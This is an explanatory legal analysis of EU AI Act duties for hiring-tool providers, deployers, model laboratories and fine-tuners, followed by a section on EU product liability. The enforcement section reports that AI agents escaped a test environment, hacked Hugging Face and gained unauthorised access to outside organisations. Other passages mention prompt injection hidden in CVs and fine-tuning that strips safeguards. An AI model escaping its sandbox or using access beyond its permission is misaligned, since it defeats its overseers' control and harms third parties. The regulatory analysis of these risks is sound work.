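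The firm must also write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, build the tool so that it logs events automatically, and give employers instructions that describe its limitations. The documentation must state how accurate the tool is for the particular groups it is meant to be used on. A provider that does not test its tool is therefore already in breach of the EU Act, even though a developer in Colorado may be safer if it never tests.

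To allow human oversight, the provider must design the tool so that a recruiter can understand its limits, interpret a score, override it and stop the tool. The design should also help recruiters notice when they are trusting the scores too readily. The tool must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for which the Act gives no figure. It must also cope with errors and withstand attacks, such as instructions hidden in a CV.

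Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. The provider of a hiring tool does this itself, then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. Some biometric systems need an independent assessor, and AI in a regulated product goes through that product's own assessment procedure. Official technical standards would make self-assessment easier, because a provider that follows them is presumed to comply, but the standards are late.

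After the sale, the firm must collect and analyse information on how the tool performs. If it has reason to think the tool breaks the rules, the firm must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool and tell its customers. If the tool also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the firm must investigate the cause and notify the authorities. It must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner for deaths and certain other cases. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against applicants can qualify.

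### What the employer must do

An employer that buys the tool has fewer duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As far as it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. An employer that ranked lorry drivers with a tool designed for office jobs would probably fail this test. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool in decisions about them, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

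If the employer has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when its staff follow the instructions, it must promptly inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. For example, if it notices that applicants over 50 almost never reach an interview, it must stop using the scores while the software firm looks for the cause. But the employer monitors the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", so if these do not ask it to compare results by age, it may never notice the pattern. Colorado's current Act does not require the employer to report such a risk or suspend use.

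Some deployers must also assess a system's likely effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe whom the system will affect, what harm it might do, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. A public hospital that uses the hiring tool must carry out this assessment, but an ordinary private employer does not have to. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments.

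An article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that deployers often mistakenly believe compliance is "the vendor's job". An employer that believes this may not keep the records or make the reports that the provider needs for its own monitoring.

### When another company becomes the provider

Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to a company that rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk (amended text from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk).

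| What happens | New provider | What the earlier provider owes |
|---|---|---|
| An employer puts its own name on the software firm's tool | Employer | Documentation, known limitations and access for testing |
| A consultant fine-tunes the tool on past hiring decisions and makes it biased | Probably the consultant | The same |
| An employer uses a general chatbot to rank CVs | Employer | The same, unless the chatbot's provider clearly ruled out high-risk uses |

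For rebranding alone, the companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. The consultant's fine-tuning would probably count as substantial, since it makes the tool discriminate. If the consultant acts only on the employer's behalf, the employer might be the new provider instead. Under Colorado's current Act, the fine-tuning alone would not make the consultant a developer.

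The EU Act is also clearer than Colorado's law on the chatbot case. Schnurr expects that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk field would usually change its purpose and make the deployer its provider. A recruiter who pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot could make the employer responsible for the risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment of a system it cannot inspect. The employer therefore has a strong reason to forbid the practice or buy a tool built for hiring, but the chatbot's maker has little reason to change anything.

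The earlier provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. The original Act required it to supply "necessary information" and technical access. The Omnibus specifies that this includes adequate documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, where these are relevant to compliance.

The duty to cooperate does not apply if the earlier provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The maker of a general chatbot can do this with a sentence in its terms. The employer then has all the provider's duties but no right under this rule to the information it needs to fulfil them. The software firm could hardly rely on this exception for its hiring tool, because the tool was high-risk from the start.

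### What component suppliers must agree in writing

A different part of Article 25 covers a laboratory that supplies only a model. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider will receive to comply fully with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things supplied, so the rule now clearly covers such a laboratory.

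Schnurr works out what a supplier might have to provide. For the hiring tool, the laboratory might describe the risks it had found in the model, the tests it had run and the conditions in which the model performs worse. It might also warn the software firm about updates and about serious incidents in other products that use the same model. The incident warnings could be especially useful, because an age bias in a rival's tool may have the same cause as one in the firm's own. Schnurr also suggests access to the laboratory's logs, which API customers typically don't have.

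Nothing on this list requires the laboratory to retrain the model. Schnurr thinks suppliers should pass on corrections once they exist. The system's provider must investigate serious incidents, and a supplier has to help only as far as the rule on written agreements requires.

The law is less certain when the software firm buys access to the model from a cloud company and has no contract with the laboratory. Schnurr recommends that information be passed along the existing contracts, from the laboratory to the cloud company and then to the software firm. This is practical, since the firm cannot sign agreements with suppliers it cannot identify. But Article 25 does not set out the laboratory's duties to the cloud company, so the information may not reach the software firm. Colorado's draft rules on midstream developers address a similar gap.

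Schnurr also argues that suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses of their components, unless their own conduct, such as marketing, shows that they accepted those uses. Article 25 contains no such exception for component suppliers. The recommendation would suit technology companies, and Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. It still makes sense for a search engine that an AI agent happens to consult, because the search engine's owner may not know that a hiring tool is involved. It is less convincing for a laboratory that forbids hiring tools in its terms but earns substantial revenue from them.

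If a laboratory refuses to sign, the software firm has to find another supplier, because the duty to have an agreement binds both sides. This gives laboratories that want the business a reason to cooperate. But a small firm will probably have to accept the laboratory's standard terms, and could be in breach if those terms leave out something it needs. The Commission's AI Office may publish model contract terms, but companies would not have to use them.

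Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, such as volunteers who maintain a program for extracting text from CVs, do not need a written agreement. The exception does not cover general-purpose models, so a laboratory that publishes its model's weights still needs one, although it may not know who has downloaded them. It also does not cover anyone who offers a complete hiring tool under an open licence, because that person is the provider of a high-risk system and has the usual duties.

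### The new dates and the exemption for older systems

The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. The Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of standards and guidance, but legislators chose fixed dates, as CERRE notes. The duties will therefore apply even if the standards are late again.

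A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers both deployers and providers, and it extends to new copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

This exemption could discourage corrections. A software firm that launches a biased hiring tool in November 2027 may keep selling it to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements. If it later switches to a fairer model, a regulator may treat the switch as a significant design change, and all the duties would then apply. The firm might therefore save money by not correcting the bias. Guidance that simple corrections do not count as significant design changes would reduce this problem. It is also unclear whether a laboratory that updates its model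 behind an API changes the design of every customer's tool.

### Who can be fined, and for what

Under *Chapter XII* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider or deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The Omnibus extends this lower limit to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as somewhat larger companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets.

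The next table applies these limits to four hypothetical companies.

| Company | Annual turnover | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small software firm | €4 million | Provider's duties | €120,000 |
| Small mid-cap software firm | €100 million | Provider's duties | €3 million |
| Large employer | €1 billion | Deployer's duties | €30 million |
| Laboratory that supplies only the model | €20 billion | Written agreement with the provider | €600 million |

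The laboratory faces the largest possible fine, but only for failing in its duties under Article 25, not for training a biased model. The Omnibus added this fine for "providers and operators". A laboratory probably qualifies as the provider of a general-purpose model, but a company that supplies only data or computing power may be neither, so it is doubtful whether the fine applies to it.

The list of fines omits the fundamental rights assessment. Each member state must set its own penalties for breaches that the list does not cover.

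For the small software firm, €120,000 is less than many corrections would cost. An order to withdraw its only product would be a much greater threat to the firm, while the laboratory would lose one customer.

Enforcement also depends on whether the same company built the model and the system. If a laboratory sells a hiring tool based on its own model, the Omnibus generally gives the AI Office exclusive power to supervise that tool. The office can inspect the laboratory, demand access to the system and order corrections, which the laboratory can make by retraining the model. If an independent software firm sells a tool based on the laboratory's model, a national authority supervises the tool. That authority can ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model, but the high-risk rules do not let it order the laboratory to retrain the model.

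### Whether the duties fall on the right company

Critics of this design argue that it makes the provider responsible for things it cannot control. Schnurr cites several studies concluding that providers in complicated supply chains cannot meet all their duties alone. Cobbe, Veale and Singh, in a separate paper that Schnurr also cites, describe a limited "accountability horizon", meaning that a company may not know the full supply chain it operates in. A small firm that rents a model through an API, for example, can filter inputs, adjust scores or change supplier. But if every available model scores long careers too low, the firm's only complete remedy may be to stop selling the tool.

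The design is defensible because the software firm knows what the tool is for, and employers and regulators need one company that answers for the whole product. The argument that a laboratory cannot test its model for every use applies here as it does in Colorado. Schnurr warns that extending high-risk duties to suppliers of general tools could burden harmless uses too. Suppliers that find the duties excessive might refuse to serve high-risk fields such as medicine, where AI could do a great deal of good.

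These are good reasons not to give the laboratory all of the provider's duties, but weaker reasons for letting it ignore a flaw that several software firms have traced to its model. The law could require a laboratory to investigate such reports and correct the flaw where feasible, without making it assess every use in advance. For now, a software firm has to get the laboratory to promise this by contract, or rely on the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models.

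The high-risk rules do put some indirect pressure on the laboratory. Because every provider of a hiring tool must test it, more firms should discover which models are biased, and they can switch to others. The strength of this pressure will depend on how strictly regulators interpret the requirements. In the game that Laufer and colleagues analysed, a strict safety floor for the specialist made the developer contribute just enough to keep the specialist in the market. A requirement for "appropriate" accuracy, which the software firm assesses for itself, may be too loose to have that effect.

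## The EU AI Act on general-purpose models and those who modify them

The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to the laboratory directly, whatever its customers build. They took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone them. Most require the laboratory only to write documents and pass on information. The makers of the most powerful models must also reduce certain large-scale risks, which probably do not include age bias in a hiring tool.

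### Which models the rules cover

The range of tasks a model can perform is hard to measure, so the European Commission also considers how much computation was used to train it. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

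Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate other models. A developer whose model meets the threshold must notify the Commission.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg see two weaknesses in this definition. They note that the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of "the most advanced" models. Taken literally, this means the stricter duties would stop applying to an older model once better ones appeared, even though it had become no safer. They argue for a stable standard, which fits the fixed threshold better. They also warn that a small model trained to imitate a large one can acquire much of its ability with far less computing power. They would treat such a model like the original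 unless there was evidence of a difference.

### What every model provider must document

Article 53 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 53*, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results and give it to the AI Office on request. The provider must also give information to businesses that intend to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

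The information for businesses matters most to the software firm in the hiring example. It must let the firm understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet its own duties under the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, the size and format of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Unlike a developer in Colorado, a laboratory cannot avoid this duty by never offering its model for hiring.

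The AI Office can obtain more information about a model than the software firm can. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* includes methods for detecting identifiable biases in the training data, but Annex XII has no matching item. The software firm can argue that it needs this information to check its hiring tool for bias, and the general wording of Article 53 supports that argument. But a laboratory could still supply everything listed in Annex XII without mentioning bias.

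Article 53 does not require the laboratory to fix the problems it finds in its model. If tests show that the model rates long careers poorly, the laboratory can record the result, tell its customers and leave the model unchanged.

Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both documentation duties if the laboratory also publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The copyright policy and the training summary are still compulsory, and INNOQ's *Article 53* notes that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Anyone can test an open model, which is a good reason for requiring less paperwork, but no one can tell from its weights which training data caused a bias. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with Article 25, which still requires the same laboratory to have a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk hiring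 tool.

HaystackID (2026) reports that developers have longer to comply for older models, with a deadline of 2 August 2027 for those placed on the market before 2 August 2025. A software firm that builds on one of these may therefore have to wait for the model's documentation.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The next table compares them with the duties on all providers.

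| Duty | Which models | Must the laboratory correct the model's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All but exempt open-source models | No |
| Information for businesses building on the model | All but exempt open-source models | No |
| Copyright policy and training summary | All | No |
| Evaluation, including adversarial testing | Systemic risk | No, but it may find risks that need mitigation |
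| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks | Systemic risk | Yes, unless another safeguard is enough |
| Reporting serious incidents | Systemic risk | No |
| Cybersecurity | Systemic risk | No |

*Article 55* of the AI Act requires the provider to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use. This is the only duty in the table that can oblige a laboratory to change what its model does, though the laboratory may be able to mitigate the risk without changing the model. If a model can help plan a cyberattack, for example, the laboratory could retrain it to refuse, or block such requests with a filter on its API. A filter does not help once the laboratory has published the weights, because anyone running a copy can leave it out.

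The incident duty requires a laboratory to report incidents and "possible corrective measures", but that duty does not require the laboratory to carry out the measures. The cybersecurity duty covers the model and the computers that hold it. It should make the weights harder to steal, but it does not make the model behave better for legitimate customers.

Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, a developer should evaluate a model before its first release and continue to assess and mitigate the risks afterwards.

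### The Code of Practice

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these broad duties into more specific commitments. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, while Meta declined to sign.

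A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. Under the safety chapter, a company should define in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, test its model against that standard, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

This leaves much of the judgement to the company. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Outside checks seem especially important because a laboratory that sets a lenient standard can save money on mitigation and release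 its model sooner.

### Whether bias in hiring is a systemic risk

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks that the AI Office emphasises: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. These are very different from the risk posed by a biased hiring tool.

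The last item gives a rejected applicant some basis for an argument. Discrimination violates a fundamental right, and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to such rights that can spread "at scale across the value chain". If most hiring tools used the same few models, a bias in one model could exclude the same older applicants from jobs at thousands of employers, and no single employer or software firm would see the whole effect.

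The definition also requires the risk to be specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is difficult to show for age bias, because a much weaker model can learn the same bias from the same data. A regulator would therefore probably treat age bias as an ordinary failure, which the software firm must deal with under the high-risk rules. The ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws fits the requirement far better, because weaker models lack it.

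If the provider of a model with systemic risk learned that its model had contributed to unlawful discrimination, it might have to inform the AI Office, because such discrimination can count as a serious incident. The provider could report the incident without retraining the model.

### When a modifier becomes a model provider

The articles of the Act do not clearly cover a business that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model. Article 25 deals with changes to high-risk systems. Recital 109 provides that after a modification the duties "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning", but does not specify which company has them. Hacker and Holweg argue that the modifier must have them, because the original developer often does not know about the change. They add that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

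The Commission takes the same view in its guidelines, which do not bind the court, but it excludes most modifiers. A modifier becomes a provider only if it causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", according to a passage quoted by the news site PYMNTS. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model.

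The calculation is straightforward. A common estimate of training compute is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights. A laboratory that trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk. One-third of that is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The next table applies the one-third criterion to three hypothetical modifications that retrain the whole model.

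| Modification | Training tokens | FLOP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 past hiring decisions | 10 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0002% |
| Further training on a large medical library | 100 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 2% |
| Adding many new languages | 6 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 120% |

Modification does not change the number of parameters, so that number cancels out. A modifier reaches the threshold only by training on about a third as many tokens as the laboratory did, which here means 5 trillion. Hardly any business that adapts a leading model for its own use will come close.

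Laboratories often keep their training compute secret, so the guidelines include a fallback threshold for modifiers that do not know the figure and cannot estimate it. The trade news site PPC Land reports that this threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and one-third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it does not.

The fallback is usually stricter than the main criterion. If a company trained the model in the example on another 3 trillion tokens, it would use 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is below the main criterion's threshold of 6 × 10²⁴ but above the fallback, so the company would count as a provider only if it did not know how much compute was used to train the original model. A company making large modifications therefore has good reason to ask the laboratory for that figure.

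A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its own changes, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. If a company became a provider by adding languages to a laboratory's model, it would document the new training data and tests, but not the laboratory's original work.

### Why computing power is a poor guide to risk

Earlier experiments found that fine-tuning on even a small set of harmless examples can weaken a model's safeguards. The first modification in the table could do this with 1/500,000 of the compute needed to meet the threshold. Adding languages would exceed the threshold, though it might not make the model more dangerous.

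Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that uses hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk, creating a "hate bot". If the organisation does not count as a provider, it has no duty under Article 55 to assess or mitigate the new risk. The high-risk rules do not apply either, because an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system. The model's original developer did not make the change and may not know about it.

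Whether this organisation would be a provider under the guidelines is uncertain. It would almost certainly use far less than one-third of the original model's compute, but the underlying test also includes a significant change in systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, describes the assessment as case by case, with a presumption that modifiers above one-third are providers. That would allow the AI Office to act against a small but dangerous modification. The technology news site The Stack, by contrast, reports one-third as a condition that every modifier must meet before the rules apply. A small business would have little reason to expect the rules to apply below that threshold.

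The original laboratory may have some responsibility too. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's use, and removing safeguards through the laboratory's own fine-tuning service is a foreseeable use. A reasonable reading is that the laboratory must test how easily fine-tuning removes those safeguards. A laboratory that publishes its weights would have to test this before release, since it cannot control later copies.

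The gap matters less for the hiring tool. A consultant that fine-tunes the tool and makes it biased would probably become the provider of the high-risk system under Article 25, even though it would not become a model provider.

The Commission chose a simple measure partly to protect small businesses. A spokesperson told The Stack that many European companies modify existing models, and that those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened". A company can also calculate its compute before it begins, whereas an assessment of risk requires judgement and may change after testing. These are reasonable grounds for using the threshold to exclude routine work, especially as Williams and colleagues found few verified cases of modifications causing harm, but they do not justify ignoring evidence that a small modification has removed a safeguard.

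### Hacker and Holweg's proposal for shared compliance

Hacker and Holweg would combine the compute threshold with "consequence scanning", in which the modifier considers whether its change creates a new risk or worsens an existing one. A small modification could then count as substantial because of its effects. The modifier's duties would increase with the size of the change and the likelihood and severity of the harm.

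They would also divide the testing. The laboratory would test the original model on standard benchmarks and publish the results and known risks. The modifier would test its own version in the setting where people will use it. For the hiring tool, the laboratory might check for general age bias, while the consultant would test the fine-tuned model on real job descriptions and CVs.

Running the same inputs through both versions would help show which company caused a failure. Hacker and Holweg conclude that the laboratory should generally not be responsible for risks that arise solely from how someone else applies its model. They make an exception if, for example, the laboratory failed to warn of a known limitation.

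The modifier would use failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for ranking possible faults, to decide what to test. A company usually rates each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ratings. If the consultant's model sometimes returned a score in the wrong format, that fault might rate 2 × 6 × 1 = 12. An age bias might be less frequent but far more serious and harder to notice, rating 8 × 4 × 8 = 256, so the consultant would look for it first.

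The proposal also includes a public database of models and their modifications. It would simplify compliance for small and medium-sized businesses, but they would remain fully liable for harm.

Comparing the original and modified models would be useful, but it can oversimplify who is to blame. If a laboratory's model refuses every harmful request in the standard tests but loses its safeguards after almost any fine-tuning, the comparison would implicate the modifier, even though only the laboratory can make those safeguards sturdier. A fair test would also have to examine how the original model responds to ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison also requires access to the original model, which the laboratory may have withdrawn from its API by the time someone discovers the harm.

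Consequence scanning would rely on the modifier to assess its own change, even though the modifier would have fewer duties if it found no added risk. It may also know too little about how the original model was trained to predict the effects of its change. Thousands of businesses would have to do this assessment, most of them for harmless projects, and a laboratory could not test jointly with each of them.

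The simple check described earlier, which runs the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, could reduce these problems. Only a modifier whose model had become noticeably less safe would need to do more. The check would cost little and catch many cases that the compute threshold misses, but it would not detect harms specific to one use, such as age bias in hiring.

Hacker and Holweg defend placing duties on the original developer because it is the cheapest cost avoider. That argument supports requiring developers to correct common flaws as well as systemic ones. It fits poorly with their suggestion that a business that puts its own name on a general-purpose model should be treated as the model's provider. Under that suggestion, PromptCompany would take on duties by calling a model "PromptCompany-GPT" but not by calling it "UnicornGPT". The name may mislead customers about who made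 the model, but it does not give the business any more power to correct the model.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the office can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective or risk-mitigation measures. In serious cases, the office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if the dialogues fail.

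An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The maximum fine is again 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large laboratory, that could far exceed the cost of retraining a model. But the AI Office cannot impose a fine merely because a model gives older applicants lower scores. It would have to find that the company had breached a specific duty, for example by withholding required information or failing to mitigate a systemic risk.

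The AI Office has opened a dedicated channel through which businesses that build on general-purpose models can report a provider's infringements. A firm that cannot get the information it needs under Article 53 could use this channel without suing its supplier, and the office treats reports as confidential. This may help a small firm that lacks the bargaining power to insist on better documents.

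The office has limited staff for this work. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how laboratories prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission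 can issue a second one and fine the company if it doesn't answer that one.

Two incidents have since become the main test of the rules. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

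Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In November the Commission asked for more detail. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

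Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission said it had sent only requests for information and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, there were no reports of a fine or a recall under these rules.

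Any formal case will have to address the Act's exemption for research, because both incidents happened during tests and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers laboratory testing. Stanciuc reports the opposing view that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, since it requires providers to mitigate risks from a model's "development" as well as its use. The Commission's case would be stronger for a model already on the market, because the laboratory would then clearly have had continuing duties when the test went wrong.

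## European product liability: who must compensate the victim

Fines under the AI Act go into public budgets, but people injured by an AI product can seek compensation under Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the European Union's product liability directive, which makes the companies behind a defective product strictly liable. The directive covers physical injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not a job interview lost because of a hiring tool.

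Suppose instead that a heating firm sells a controller for blocks of flats. The controller sends temperature readings to a laboratory's model, which calculates how hot the water should be. A landlord buys the controller, and one night it sends scalding water to a tenant's shower. Her medical costs and lost wages come to €100,000. The heating firm is the system builder, and the landlord is the deployer.

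### Which products and countries the Directive covers

The Directive replaces a 1985 directive for products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to govern older products. The original text read "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither set of rules. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date on 7 May.

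The new rules will also cover some older AI products, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one. Under the preamble to the EU directive, the modification can come from a software update or from an AI system's continuous learning. If the heating firm launched its controller in 2025 and a 2027 update let the model override the temperature limit, the new rules would probably apply from the date of the update.

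The Directive binds governments, which must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, a victim generally cannot rely on the Directive against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), three states had finished by August and twelve had draft laws, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

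| State | Latest known step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Parliament adopted the law | 16 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Parliament adopted the law | 25 June 2026 |
| Croatia | Amended its Civil Obligations Act | 7 July 2026 |
| Germany | Bundestag adopted the law | 8 October 2026 |
| Austria | Consultation on a draft closed | 12 November 2026 |
| Sweden | Parliamentary committee backed the bill | 19 November 2026 |

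Germany's bill has passed, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and Hausding (2026) gives the date of the vote in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. The German law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Sweden's bill would apply only from 1 January 2027, and its parliament planned to vote on 25 November, according to the parliamentary notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag 2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive (CMS, *Transposition Time*).

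### How the tenant proves her claim

The tenant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

Software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, so the laboratory cannot avoid the Directive by renting out its model through an API. Information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product, so there is some doubt about whether the Directive applies when a health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. Its maker could argue that the answer is only information. But the chatbot produced the answer by running, and according to the preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution". The second argument seems stronger, though courts will have to settle the point.

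A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how people can be expected to use the product, including some careless use, and any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. Unlike a developer under Colorado's Act, the heating firm could not protect itself by writing in the manual that the water might occasionally scald.

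Releasing a better version of a model does not by itself make the earlier one defective, so a developer can correct its model without conceding every claim about the old one.

Once the tenant has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. This could include records of the controller's readings, the model's answers and any tests for dangerous temperatures. The defendant may have to compile material into a new document and present it clearly. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing.

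The Directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. If the tenant sues only the heating firm, she may be unable to obtain the laboratory's test results unless national procedure allows it. She therefore has a reason to sue both companies.

**Presumptions.** If a defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage in ordinary use, which probably describes a shower that scalds someone. Burns are typical of that defect, so the court would also presume that the defect caused them. Once the AI Act's safety requirements apply, breaching them can also support a presumption of defect.

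The claim against the laboratory is harder to prove because the malfunction shows only that the controller was defective. The cause might be a broken sensor or the heating firm's instructions to the model. Another presumption may help if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity. The tenant then needs to show only that the model was likely to be defective, or that the defect was a likely cause of the damage. She does not have to explain how the model works or prove that its workings make her case difficult.

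Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. The laboratory could rerun the model on the recorded readings and show that it returned safe temperatures, although this would be less convincing if the model's answers vary. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which would help claimants but may go further than the Directive permits. With a few exceptions, states may not make their rules stricter or looser than the Directive's text.

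The tenant has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. Her right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Covered? |
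|---|---|
| The tenant's burns and the wages she loses while recovering | Yes |
| A medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| Family photographs that an AI agent deletes, with no free way to recover them | Yes |
| A freelancer's client files that an agent deletes | No, because the data have a professional use |
| A laptop for both work and private use that overheats because of another defective product | Yes |
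| The defective controller itself | No |
| Savings lost through an AI system's bad investment advice | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An interview lost because of age bias | No, because discrimination alone does not count |

Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Januschewsky notes that the new rules drop the €500 excess for property damage, so victims can claim small losses in full. Few people would go to court alone over a €200 repair, but organisations may be able to bring claims on behalf of many victims.

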